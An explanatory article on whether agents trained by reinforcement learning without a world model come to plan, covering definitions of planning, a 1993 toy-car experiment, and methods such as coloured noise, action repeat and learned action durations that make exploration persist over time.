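# Emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning: what counts as a plan when no one supervises it

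## What are model-free learning and planning?

Emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning occurs when an agent that learned purely by trial and error develops plan-like behaviour, or something like a plan inside its neural network. No one gave the agent a model of its world or showed it a correct plan. Researchers have looked for such planning in simulated robots, simulated cars and programs that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Much of the argument over whether these agents really plan is about what counts as a model and how much the designers had already built in.

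### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the consequences of their actions. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the exchange between an agent and its environment to three signals. At each time step, the agent receives a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and a new state. For a car in a simulator, the action might be a steering angle and a pressure on the accelerator, and the reward might be a small positive number for each metre of progress and a large negative one for a crash.

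Strictly, a state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Researchers call what the agent's sensors provide an observation, and it often contains less than the state. For example, a camera image leaves out a cyclist behind a parked van.

A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. It may output a single action or a probability for each possible action. Sutton and Barto allow that a policy may be a simple lookup table or may involve extensive computation, even a search, so a policy may or may not plan.

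The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers usually express this as the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. A discount factor close to 1 gives distant rewards nearly full weight, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

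The state value V(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent with good Q-values can choose the action with the largest value. V alone is not enough, because the agent would also need to know which state each action leads to.

Agents have to estimate these values from experience, and the central method is the temporal-difference update:

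V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state, r is the reward received in moving to it, and the step size α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the update with a drive home from work. The commuter is only predicting her travel time, so the "reward" is the minutes elapsed, with no discounting. On leaving the highway, she expects the rest of the drive to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later she is behind a slow truck on a minor road and expects 10 more. She now expects the drive from the exit to take 10 + 10 = 20 minutes in total, so the error is 5. With α = 0.5, her estimate for the exit rises from 15 to 17.5. She can make this correction while still behind the truck. If she had waited for the actual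 time, 23 minutes, the same step size would have raised the estimate to 19.

Each update compares only two neighbouring moments. Over many drives, though, these updates carry information about the minor road back to the value of the highway exit, then the car park, then the office door. A value can therefore reflect consequences hundreds of steps away even if the agent never considers them when it acts. This makes it hard to infer planning from sensible behaviour.

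### Actors, critics and memory

Many agents in this literature learn both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. In the simplest version, training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. In continuous control, where an action consists of real numbers such as the torques on a robot's joints, the critic commonly learns Q(s, a), and training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher Q. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and Yu, 2022) describes a standard algorithm of this type, soft actor-critic, which also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random so that it keeps exploring. Such agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of their past transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and a next state.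 These transitions include the agent's mistakes, and they don't indicate what it should have done. Training samples them at random, so a single experience can serve many updates and successive updates are less alike.

Some agents also need a memory while they act. A policy that receives only the current camera image loses the cyclist as soon as the van hides him. A recurrent neural network can retain this information by carrying a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next and combining it with each new observation. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used a recurrent network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which runs its recurrent computation several times before each action. Hidden states are usually used to keep track of the past, but training preserves whatever helps to earn reward, which could include information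 about what the agent will do next.

### With a model and without one

In reinforcement learning, a model is anything an agent can use to predict the next state and reward from the current state and an action. Model-based methods use these predictions to choose actions. Model-free methods learn values or a policy directly from rewards, without an explicit model. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as the first fundamental distinction among reinforcement learning algorithms. It then divides model-free methods into those that estimate values and derive a policy from them, and those that adjust the policy directly. Some model-based methods learn their model from data, while others start with a known one, such as the rules of a board game.

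Before moving at a fork in a maze, a model-based agent can compute where the left branch leads, and where the branches after that lead. A model-free agent with Q-values compares a number for "left" with a number for "right". Those numbers may be excellent, but the agent learned them on earlier trips. Sutton and Barto accordingly describe model-free methods as explicit trial-and-error learners, "viewed as almost the opposite of planning".

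"Model-free" describes how an agent is trained and which parts its designers supplied, not what its network computes after training. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say specifically that such agents lack an *explicit* world model. A large network might still learn to encode how boxes slide or how traffic moves, if that helped it earn reward. Whether any network has done so is an empirical question.

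### Planning in the background and planning on the spot

Sutton and Barto define planning in two ways. Early in their book, it is any method of choosing actions by considering possible future situations before the agent meets them. Later, it is any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. An agent without a model cannot plan under the later definition, but it might under the earlier one, if "considering" can happen inside a network that nobody designed for that purpose.

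They also separate two occasions for planning. Background planning improves the policy or the values ahead of time. Their main example is Dyna, an architecture in which the agent goes through the following cycle:

1. It takes a real action and updates its Q-values from the result.
2. It records the result in a model.
3. It picks some state and action from its past, gets the model's prediction of what would follow, and updates its Q-values as if this had really happened. It repeats this step as often as time allows.

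A Dyna agent uses planning only to improve its Q-values, and when it acts, it just looks them up. This kind of planning can be very close to model-free learning. In the simplest Dyna agent, the model is a table that returns whatever happened the last time the agent tried a given action in a given state. Using this table is similar to sampling from a replay buffer, which by convention still counts as model-free.

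Decision-time planning means choosing the current action by considering possible future actions and their predicted consequences. The agent plans anew in each state it reaches, choosing one action each time. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2024) calls this online planning and calls background planning offline planning. Most claims about emergent planning concern decision-time planning, because it requires a trained agent to consider future actions and their consequences as it acts.

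Tree search is the classical form of planning. Starting from the current state, the model generates the states that each available action would lead to, then the states that could follow those, and so on to some depth. A value function scores the last states generated. The search passes these scores back to the current state, keeping the best score wherever the agent has a choice, and the agent takes the action with the best score. MuZero, which Bush and colleagues cite as a standard example, searches a model of its environment using Monte Carlo tree search, a variant that builds the tree through repeated simulations.

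Robotics more often uses model-predictive control. As Zhang and colleagues formulate it, the central step is to find, given the state s, the sequence of actions [a₀, a₁, …] with the lowest cost C(s, [a₀, a₁, …]). Calculating the cost requires a model. A car's controller might compare many steering sequences for the next few seconds, predict the path each would produce, and score the paths for delay and risk of collision. It then executes only the first steering command of the best sequence, discards the rest and optimises again from the new state. A controller can therefore have a full plan at every step without being committed to following it.

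Planning at the moment of decision delays action, which is tolerable in chess but can be a problem when driving. Its advantage is flexibility. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that with an accurate model, behaviour can adapt quickly towards the optimum, without waiting for new rewards to correct old habits.

### Where plans usually come from

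The straightforward way to get a network to output plans is to train it on plans. This is supervised learning, in which each training example pairs a situation with the correct answer, called a label. A plan label is a correct plan or trajectory. Recordings of human driving supply these labels easily, because the sensor readings at each moment can be paired with the path the driver followed over the next few seconds. The network is then trained to output that path. For a robot arm, the labels can come from an expert's demonstrations of the task.

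The expert can also be a planning program. Researchers can run a slow search on many problems and train a fast network to copy its answers. Guez and colleagues use a case like this to question the usual definitions of planning, asking whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should count as planning.

DeepMind's Go programs show that an agent can have a model without learning from human labels. AlphaGo began with supervised learning from nearly 30 million moves by human experts, though these were labels for single moves, not whole plans. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human moves but still had the rules of Go and a tree search that used them. Emergent planning would be most surprising in agents that have neither human labels nor a built-in search.

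An agent trained without plan labels receives only rewards and is never shown which sequence of actions is right. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want, not how to achieve it, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. Designers can still provide knowledge of how to achieve the goal in other ways, such as through the initial policy or the network's structure. The reward can also contain such knowledge. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers infer a reward from an expert's behaviour and then train an agent on it, so the agent's goal comes from demonstrations it never sees.

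### Where a plan could show itself

If a plan formed without labels, researchers could look for it in behaviour, in an explicit multi-step output, or in hidden activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it runs.

Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour. They distinguish look-ahead, which is a mechanism, from foresight, which is its effect, and they test for the effect, for instance by checking whether an agent does better when it has extra time to compute before moving. This approach works on any agent, whatever its internal structure. Its weakness is that well-trained values can produce far-sighted behaviour without any look-ahead when the agent acts, as in the commuter example.

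An explicit output is easier to inspect. Most policies output one action per step, but Zhang and colleagues built one that outputs a sequence of future actions, which anyone can compare with the agent's later actions. The designers built this output into the network, so it would produce a sequence even before training. Only the content of the sequence and the way the agent uses it can count as learned.

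Hidden activations are the hardest of these places to inspect, and a plan found there would be the most interesting. An agent that outputs one action at a time might hold the rest of its plan in its activations, as Bush and colleagues argue for a Sokoban agent. To find such a plan, researchers have to decode the activations and then check that the agent acts on what they decoded. They also need to decide what an internal representation must do to count as a plan.

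It is not obvious why this kind of training would produce a plan. The return adds up rewards, the temporal-difference update compares successive value estimates, and the actor shifts towards actions of higher value. None of these formulas contains a term for a plan. Two agents that take the same actions in the same circumstances earn the same reward, even if one looked ten steps ahead and the other merely reacted, so training can favour planning only if it leads to better actions. Good value estimates also let an agent take the distant future into account when choosing an action, without ever representing what it will do next.

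## When does a sequence of actions count as a plan?

A driver who follows a smooth curve into a parking space may have chosen the curve in advance or may be correcting the steering from moment to moment. Anyone looking for plans in a reward-trained agent has to decide what distinguishes these cases, and existing definitions of planning conflict on this point.

### Looking ahead with a model

In classical artificial intelligence, planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from a known current state to a known goal state. In reinforcement learning, it means searching for the actions with the best predicted long-term consequences, and the definition usually also requires the predictions to come from an explicit world model.

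This definition is easy to apply when designers have built in a model and a search, because both are identifiable parts of the program. Bush and colleagues sort planning agents by these parts. AlphaZero, a successor to DeepMind's Go programs, uses the rules of the game as its model and has a handcrafted search. MuZero learns its model but also has a handcrafted search. An agent called Thinker learns how to search as well, though it searches an explicit model. The DRC has neither part, so under the strict definition it doesn't plan, regardless of what its network computes.

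Neuroscientists tend to be less strict. Bush and colleagues quote Mattar and Lengyel, who define planning as selecting an action or sequence of actions according to how desirable its outcomes are. This definition does not specify how the agent foresees those outcomes.

### Judging by behaviour

Guez and colleagues ask what a planner should be able to do, regardless of its mechanism. They expect it to handle unfamiliar situations. Chess has too many positions for a network to learn the value of each, but a program that searches can work out the value of a new position during play. They also expect a planner to learn from relatively little experience, since the rules of chess are easier to learn than the values of all its positions. It should also do better with more time to think, especially when mistakes can't be undone, as when a Sokoban player pushes a box into a corner.

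The DRC showed all three abilities. Bush and colleagues object that some other mechanism might produce them in the environments studied. This is a serious worry for two of the abilities, because a simple rule like "turn towards the light" works in rooms the agent has never seen, and an agent could learn it from very little experience. Gains from thinking time are harder to explain without planning, because they show that the agent computes something useful before it moves. But a recurrent network might use the extra time to work out what is on the board rather than what to do.

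### Forming, evaluating and using a plan

Bush and colleagues therefore look inside the agent. In their account, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose its actions. They keep the look-ahead of the strict definition but don't require an explicit model, so the agent can predict consequences by any means.

"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" defines a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, but it uses "sequence" loosely. The plan it reports in a Sokoban agent attaches directions to squares of the board, such as "push the box left from here". The researchers also tested whether the agent kept a timed list, with one action for the next step and another for the step after, and concluded that it didn't.

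*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) gives a related definition that relies entirely on cause and effect. The paper considers a model that has to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model is planning if it picks "rabbit" at the start of the second line and steers towards it, and improvising if it writes word by word and finds a rhyme only at the end. Its behavior counts as planning only if an internal feature encodes the future word before the model writes it. Suppressing that feature early must also change the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the future word from the line.

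By this test, the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised. It ended its line with "habit", but the features for that word had an effect only at the last moment. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme in advance on the same task, so two models can both produce a good rhyme when only one has planned it. Nainani and colleagues give no verdict in cases where suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense. Their test also doesn't require the model to weigh a plan's consequences, so a model could pass it and fail the evaluation condition in Bush and colleagues' account.

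### Plans as commitments

None of these definitions requires the agent to stick to its plan, but the philosopher Michael Bratman treats this commitment as central in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He starts by asking why people form intentions about the future when they could decide everything at the time. One answer is that deliberation is slow, and people may have little time for it when they need to act. The other is that intentions help people coordinate. If Bratman decides now to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, he can arrange his weekend around the flight, and his spouse can plan to meet him.

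Such a plan is usually partial. It leaves open how he will get to the airport, which he has to decide before he leaves. Together with his other plans, it also rules out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine, for example, because he has arranged to see an old friend then. The plan is a commitment because it will normally control what he does when the time comes, and he will normally not reconsider it before then.

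This resistance has limits. Bratman has to think again if he comes to believe that he cannot fly on Sunday, but not if he merely finds another reason to fly. Other cases fall between these two. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and on arrival finds that the tickets cost more than she expected. She might well change her mind if she reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans that depend on the first one. When these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of switching, it is reasonable for her to carry on, even though she would have chosen differently had she started from scratch.

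Bratman argues against Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given one's present beliefs. On Davidson's view, one generally has no reason to act on an intention once those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this overlooks the value of stable intentions. He adds that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider an intention. They rely on habits of noticing problems, which he judges by their long-term effects rather than by how well they work each time.

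Bratman describes intentions by the roles they play, which makes his account easier to apply to a neural network. He writes about people with beliefs and desires, and it is debatable whether a Sokoban agent has either, but a network could in principle tend to continue a course of action unless certain kinds of change interrupt it. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, points out that the account leaves a gap because agents also abandon plans without reconsidering them. He proposes a further norm for such cases, called plasticity.

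### Three difficult cases

The strict definition excludes a network that imitates a planner, because the network never uses a model. Guez and colleagues used this case to question such definitions. A perfect imitator would generalise as well as the program it copies. But it might not benefit from extra thinking time, since a network with a fixed number of layers and no memory gives the same answer however much time it has. Its data efficiency could also be poor if it needed millions of the planner's answers to learn.

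Under Bush and colleagues' conditions, whether the network is planning depends on what it does internally. Its moves alone would not show whether it has learned a compressed form of search or an enormous collection of patterns. For Bratman, the answer depends on whether the original program commits to a course of action. A model-predictive controller, which optimises afresh at every step, has no commitment in his sense, and a perfect copy of it would have none either.

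A robot arm that plays back a fixed routine of recorded joint movements is not planning, though an engineer may have planned the movements before recording them. The routine extends over time, causes each movement, and continues whatever happens around the arm. But it generalises badly, evaluates nothing, and continues even when the plan has become impossible. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, describe a similar traditional view of plans, in which a planner writes a program and a simple "executive" runs it. They argue that running the program blindly fails in a world that changes. Someone going to the kitchen to fetch a pen may find the door closed, or may notice a pen on a desk just outside, and a recorded routine would not respond to either.

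The remaining case is a reflex that produces a smooth path. A robot that always turns towards the brighter side of its visual field will follow a curve to a lamp, and an observer could easily think it had chosen the route. The robot has no model and forms no plan. Yet it would meet two of Guez and colleagues' three expectations, since its rule is easy to learn and works in any room with a single lamp. It would fail only the third, because extra thinking time would not help it.

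Agre and Chapman built Pengi, a program that plays an arcade game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. When no cube is lined up with a bee, the penguin can walk to a cube, kick it so that it stops against another cube, walk round it, and kick it again at the bee. A planning system would store these four steps and take the last one because its program counter had reached four. Pengi can make the same moves without a stored plan. It picks each one from what it can see at that moment, including where a cube would slide, and makes the final kick because the cube is now lined up with the bee. Agre and Chapman conclude that Pengi acts sensibly without planning, and complain that many researchers use "planning" to mean just sensible action.

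### A working list

These cases suggest five features to look for in a plan.

1. It extends over time. The agent settles something about its later actions before it takes them. The plan may be partial, like Bratman's trip to San Francisco, and it need not be a timed list.
2. It is directed at an outcome. The actions belong together because of where they lead, so a change of goal should change the plan. This is a weaker requirement than evaluation, because an agent could aim at an outcome without comparing different ways to reach it.
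3. The agent holds it by default. Unless something relevant changes, the agent carries on.
4. The agent revises it for reasons. New circumstances that affect the outcome can lead the agent to alter or drop the plan, as they cannot with a recorded routine. A random change of direction does not count as a revision.
5. It causes the action. If the plan had been different, the agent would have acted differently. A light-seeking reflex fails here because it contains no plan that could have been different.

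The list requires neither an explicit model nor a particular origin for the plan, so a network that imitates a planner could qualify if it held a plan of its own. An agent may also have only some of these features. A model-predictive controller computes a sequence that extends over time, is directed at an outcome and causes the next action, but the controller doesn't stick to that sequence by default. It would be odd to deny that the controller plans, yet it does so without commitment. Evidence that a trained agent plans is therefore not automatically evidence that it commits to its plans, or vice versa.

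### A toy car that sought the light

Researchers were looking for plans in agents trained by reward and punishment as early as 1993. The idea behind that work came from Chapman and Agre (1987), who argued in *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity* that abstract reasoning, including planning, develops out of concrete activity. Chapman later recalled in *AI Magazine* that researchers had long assumed the reverse, that activity results from making plans and executing them. In Chapman and Agre's view, most everyday activity consists of routines, which are patterns that arise between a person and their surroundings without being represented in the person's head.

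One of Chapman and Agre's examples is a person vacuuming a dining room who keeps stopping to move the furniture. The person alternates between two tasks without thinking of it that way. Once they notice the pattern, they can improve on it by moving all the furniture first. Chapman and Agre call this step internalisation, and they suggest that a person who can also imagine carrying out a routine can consider hypothetical situations. They admitted that they did not know how internalisation happens in general. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had strongly influenced them, told them that practically everything in the paper was wrong. Chapman writes on his website, Meaningness, that he eventually came to agree.

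Meeden, McGraw and Blank (1993), in *Emergent Control and Planning in an Autonomous Vehicle*, took up the proposal that planning grows out of concrete activity. They reasoned that, if so, a neural network that controls a robot should start to show plan-like behaviour when its task is hard enough. Their robot, "carbot", was a modified toy car with touch sensors on its bumpers and two light sensors. It drove around a two-by-four-foot box with a lamp in one corner. Training the real car took about two and a half hours per 5,000 steps, so they ran the main experiments in a simulator.

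In the "light as food" task, the network had an input called the goal unit, which worked like hunger. While it was positive, the car was supposed to seek the light. When the light reading reached its maximum, the unit switched to negative, and the car was supposed to avoid the light until the reading reached its minimum. At each step, the network received a reward if the total light had changed in the right direction since the previous step, and a punishment if it hadn't. The car also had to keep moving and stay off the walls.

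The network was small and recurrent. Its inputs were the goal unit, the sensor readings, its previous motor commands and its 20 hidden activations from the previous step. It output probabilities for four motor settings, and the program sampled the settings from these. A reward made the chosen settings more likely in similar situations, and a punishment made the opposite settings more likely. Each update depended only on the reward or punishment for the latest action, because the training rule used no discounted return or value estimates.

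Besides learning from reward, the network learned to predict its next sensor readings and to reproduce its current inputs, a task known as auto-association. The training program supplied the correct answers for both. In an easier task, where the car only had to keep moving and avoid walls, networks that made predictions received punishment 13.75% of the time, against 21.88% for networks that didn't. Auto-association did not seem to help. None of these targets was a plan label, but because the network was trained to predict what it would sense next, the experiment is not a pure case of learning from reward, even though nothing in the design used the predictions to choose actions.

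Meeden and colleagues trained 20 networks, each from different random starting weights. Before training, such networks received punishment 90.42% of the time on average. The average fell to 50.71% after 100,000 steps and to 23.37% after 200,000, when the best network was at 17.78%. All 20 learned the same basic strategy. To seek the light, the car turned to face it by alternating between reversing to the right and driving forward to the left, then drove straight towards it. To avoid the light, it backed away and then turned round.

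To see how a network produced this behaviour, Meeden and colleagues applied principal component analysis to its hidden layer. This method finds the directions in which data vary most, so that the main patterns can be plotted in two or three dimensions. Seeking and avoiding occupied different regions of the plot. As the car turned towards the light, the network's state jumped back and forth between two compact regions, and as the car turned away, it jumped between two more diffuse ones. Meeden and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because many positions in the box are dark enough to end avoidance but few are bright enough to end the search for light.

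They give three reasons for calling the behaviour plan-like. First, the networks had learned to connect abstract goals with sequences of simple actions. Second, an observer could describe the behaviour as a hierarchy, with "light as food" at the top and "seek light" and "avoid light" below it. "Seek light" then divides into "orient towards light" and "go to light", with motor commands at the bottom. Third, the car could react to its surroundings without losing its overall strategy. If it met a wall on the way to the light, it backed off and then resumed its approach. They concede that the networks did not consistently anticipate and avoid punishment, made no attempt to save effort, and had few and simple strategies. They conclude that the behaviour is "interestingly plan-like".

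Of the criteria on the working list, the car best meets that of being directed at an outcome, since its behaviour changed with the goal. But the goal came from outside the network. The goal unit stayed positive until the car reached the light, which may be enough to explain why the car resumed its approach after meeting a wall. The network did not need to remember what it had been doing, because its input still specified the goal. Backing away from the wall could be a revision for a reason or a simple reaction to the touch sensors, and the behaviour would look the same in either case.

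It is also unclear whether the network determined anything about its later actions in advance. The orient-then-move strategy took several steps, but the network was rewarded at every step. The light sensors pointed 30 degrees to either side of the car, so turning towards the lamp probably raised the readings straight away. The network could then have learned the turn and the approach as separate reactions, each with its own reward. This would make the strategy a routine in Chapman and Agre's sense, without the internalisation that they thought planning required.

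The analysis of the hidden layer also doesn't show whether the network had a plan. The goal unit and the previous motor commands both fed into that layer, so even a purely reactive network would probably show different regions for seeking and avoiding, and a back-and-forth pattern as the car alternated between two manoeuvres. Meeden and colleagues did not report changing the hidden activations partway through a turn to see whether the car's later moves changed too. Without such an experiment, there is no way to know whether a plan inside the network caused those moves.

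## Why would an agent that learns by trial and error ever stick to a course of action?

Like most agents trained by reinforcement learning, the toy car got no reward for finishing a manoeuvre it had started. Commitment can still help such an agent when some strong assumptions of the standard theory fail. Under those assumptions, the theory suggests that the agent doesn't benefit from commitment.

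### Why the current state is enough

The theory treats the agent's world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of everything that follows. If the agent observes the full state and there are finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy needs only the current state.

To see why, imagine an agent that reaches the same junction by two routes and earns more afterwards when it has come by the first. The future beyond the junction doesn't depend on the route, so whatever the agent did after the first route would have worked just as well after the second. It can therefore do the same thing both times and lose nothing. Applying this argument to every state removes all dependence on the past. In symbols, the best achievable action values satisfy

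Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, b)]

where E is the average over what might happen next and the maximum is over the next action b. The agent takes the action with the highest value, and what it intended a moment ago appears nowhere in the formula. Its behaviour can still look steady. In a long corridor, "forward" may be the best action on every square, but the agent would turn round immediately if the values changed.

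Fixing actions in advance can only match this policy or do worse. Suppose an agent walks into a hall with two doors. As it enters, a coin flip unlocks one of them, and the agent can see which. The unlocked door leads to a reward of 1 and the locked one to nothing. An agent that settled on "forward, then left" before setting out earns 0.5 on average, while an agent that looks first earns 1. The general rule is

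max E[Q*(s′, b)] ≤ E[max Q*(s′, b)]

On the left, the agent picks b before it knows the next state, which engineers call open-loop control. On the right, it picks b after learning the next state, which they call closed-loop control. The two sides are equal if one action is best in every state that could come next. This is always true in a fully predictable world, because observing the next state gives the agent no new information.

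The doors also show how stored experience can mislead an agent about fixed sequences. Suppose its replay buffer contains many trips by an agent that looked first. Every "forward, then left" in the buffer earned 1, because that agent went left only when the left door was open. A critic trained on these records would value the whole sequence at 1, although carrying it out without looking earns 0.5 on average. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) analyses this kind of bias in agents that learn the values of action chunks (short sequences of future actions), and works out when it is nearly optimal to generate chunks but execute them closed-loop.

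### When commitment pays

One assumption is that the agent sees the full state. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 21 squares and doesn't know which end has the reward. The squares between the two ends all look alike, so a policy without memory has to treat them the same way. If it always goes left, it fails half the time. If it chooses at random on each square and turns back at the empty end, it takes 300 steps on average. An agent that remembers which way it is going can walk to one end and, if it finds nothing, walk to the other, which takes either 10 or 30 steps, or 20 on average.

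Delay can also make the agent's past actions affect which action is best next. If a steering command takes three steps to reach the wheels, the best next command depends on the three already on their way. An agent that ignores them will correct the same error several times and oversteer. The delay also prevents the agent from changing direction immediately, because the earlier commands will still take effect.

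Deciding may take time or computation. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) models this by subtracting a penalty η from the agent's reward whenever it ends one course of action and chooses another. If the agent continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, this is about 0.11η, compared with the full η for an agent that decides afresh at every step. The penalty plays the same role as slow deliberation in Bratman's account. Changing course can also do physical harm, such as wear on a robot's motors.

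None of these cases contradicts the theorem. It applies again once the state includes the agent's memory, the commands that have not yet taken effect, or the current course of action when switching is penalized. The theorem doesn't cover exploration, because it describes the best policy, not how an agent finds it.

### How far random actions go

Agents usually explore by adding some randomness to each action. If an agent steps left or right at random, the chance that 20 steps all go the same way is 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 524,000, because each of the last 19 has to match the first.

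An agent that takes random steps moves away from its starting point slowly. After n independent steps of length 1, its typical (root mean square) distance from the start is √n, so 400 steps take it about 20 units. If the steps have the same typical size but each has a correlation of ρ = 0.95 with the previous one (first-order autoregressive noise), the variance of the total over a long run is roughly n(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 400 × 39 = 15,600. Correcting for the finite run lowers this to about 14,800, giving a typical distance of about 120 units. An agent that picks one direction and keeps to it travels 400 units.

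*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) shows the same problem in ε-greedy agents, which take a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action they estimate to be best. In an open grid where the current policy went straight down from the top, the agent hardly ever left a narrow band around that path, even when half its actions were random. This is also why Zhang and colleagues wanted a policy that outputs several actions at once.

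### Noise that drifts

In continuous control, one remedy is to make the noise persistent. Each value of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise is the previous value moved slightly towards zero, plus a small random push. With the settings that *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes from a popular software library, each value has a correlation of 0.9985 with the one before and 0.86 with the value 100 steps earlier.

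Researchers also describe noise by its colour, a number β. The noise's power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, so a larger β gives more weight to slow variations. White noise (β = 0) is uncorrelated from one step to the next, red noise (β = 2) drifts slowly, and pink noise (β = 1) is in between. Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Pink Noise Is All You Need* that pink noise worked better than white and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of tasks, and recommended it as the default.

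Later results cast doubt on any single default. *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2023) tested noise colours in an algorithm that learns only from data its current policy has just collected. A colour of 0.5 worked best on average, but white noise was best in 6 of the 16 tasks and red noise in one. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the best colour varies. In a simulated square, white noise kept the agent near the centre and red noise left it stuck at the edges, so the right amount of persistence depends on the size of the space. The paper also tested noise whose colour rose from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, a rise the researchers had measured in babies' movements. This noise had the highest average score over 12 environments and two algorithms, though it came first in only one of the 24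 combinations. Red and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise did worst.

Red noise did much better in *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026), which covers three tasks with a simulated robot arm and one with a robot hand. When noise alone drove the arm for 50 steps, the gripper got an average of 24.5 cm from its starting point with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. Across the four tasks, 37 of 48 constant or changing colours sped up learning compared with white noise. None improved performance at the end of training, and 15 slowed learning when the task was to pick up a block and place it. López and Cruz recommend fading towards red noise, mainly because it moves the robot more smoothly. The two 2026 papers share two authors, so their conclusions about red noise probably differ because of the tasks.

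All these experiments use the noise to collect experience. López and Cruz switch it off when they test the policy, which also removes the persistence it supplied.

### Doing the same thing again

A cruder remedy is action repeat, which means executing the same action for several steps in a row. Programs that learn Atari games have long repeated each action for a fixed number of video frames, known as a frame skip. Repeating actions makes the agent travel further when it acts at random and leaves it fewer decisions to learn. But one number of repeats has to suit every situation. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in *TAAC*, found that repeating every action a fixed number of times raised soft actor-critic's average score over 14 tasks from 0.68 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 is the best method's result. On walking and running tasks, however, it lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.70.

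Dabney and colleagues instead vary the length at random, and only while exploring. With probability ε, their agent picks a random action and repeats it n times, where the probability of n is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of these runs last a single step, but about 3% last 20 steps or more, whereas independent left-right choices would produce 20 identical steps in a row only once in half a million attempts. On 57 Atari games, this method raised one strong agent's median score from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human level, mostly by helping in games where rewards are hard to find. Dabney and colleagues note that it would do badly in a maze that keeps changing direction or a room full of mines, and that an agent could walk into a wall for thousands of steps. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that random durations from a fixed distribution worked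 poorly in complex tasks, especially those with a lot of physical contact. Its method sets the duration according to how unfamiliar the current state is.

Agents can also learn how long to repeat an action. In Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *TempoRL*, one policy picks an action a and a second picks the number of steps j. The value of repeating a for j steps is

Q(s, j | a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʲ⁻¹rⱼ + γʲQ(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

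where sⱼ is the state at the end of the run and aⱼ the next action chosen there. This carries news of a distant reward back over j steps in one update. A run of seven steps also contains all the shorter runs within it, so the agent can learn from 28 of them. On a small grid with a cliff, the agent learned to reach the goal every time about 12 times faster than ordinary Q-learning, and over training it made an average of 5.2 decisions per episode instead of 27.9.

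After about 6,000 episodes, though, the TempoRL agent began to make more decisions again. By then, several durations had the same value, and the program broke ties at random. Longer durations had helped the agent learn, but once it had learned, the reward gave it no reason to prefer them.

Learning how long to hold each action can also lead an agent into a bad habit. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to play a fighting game against scripted opponents. Agents that learned how long to hold each action did about as well as agents with a well-chosen fixed frame skip. But learning the timing also made it easier to find strategies that repeated the same action, which the scripted opponents handled badly.

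TempoRL is open-loop during each run, so its agent can't stop early if something unexpected happens. Yu and colleagues' TAAC is closed-loop. At every step, the actor proposes a new action, and a second stage compares its value with the value of repeating the previous one. During training, the probability of taking the new action is

exp(Q_new/α) / [exp(Q_new/α) + exp(Q_old/α)]

where α sets how much randomness to allow. If the two values are equal, the agent repeats half the time. Over the 14 tasks, TAAC scored 0.96.

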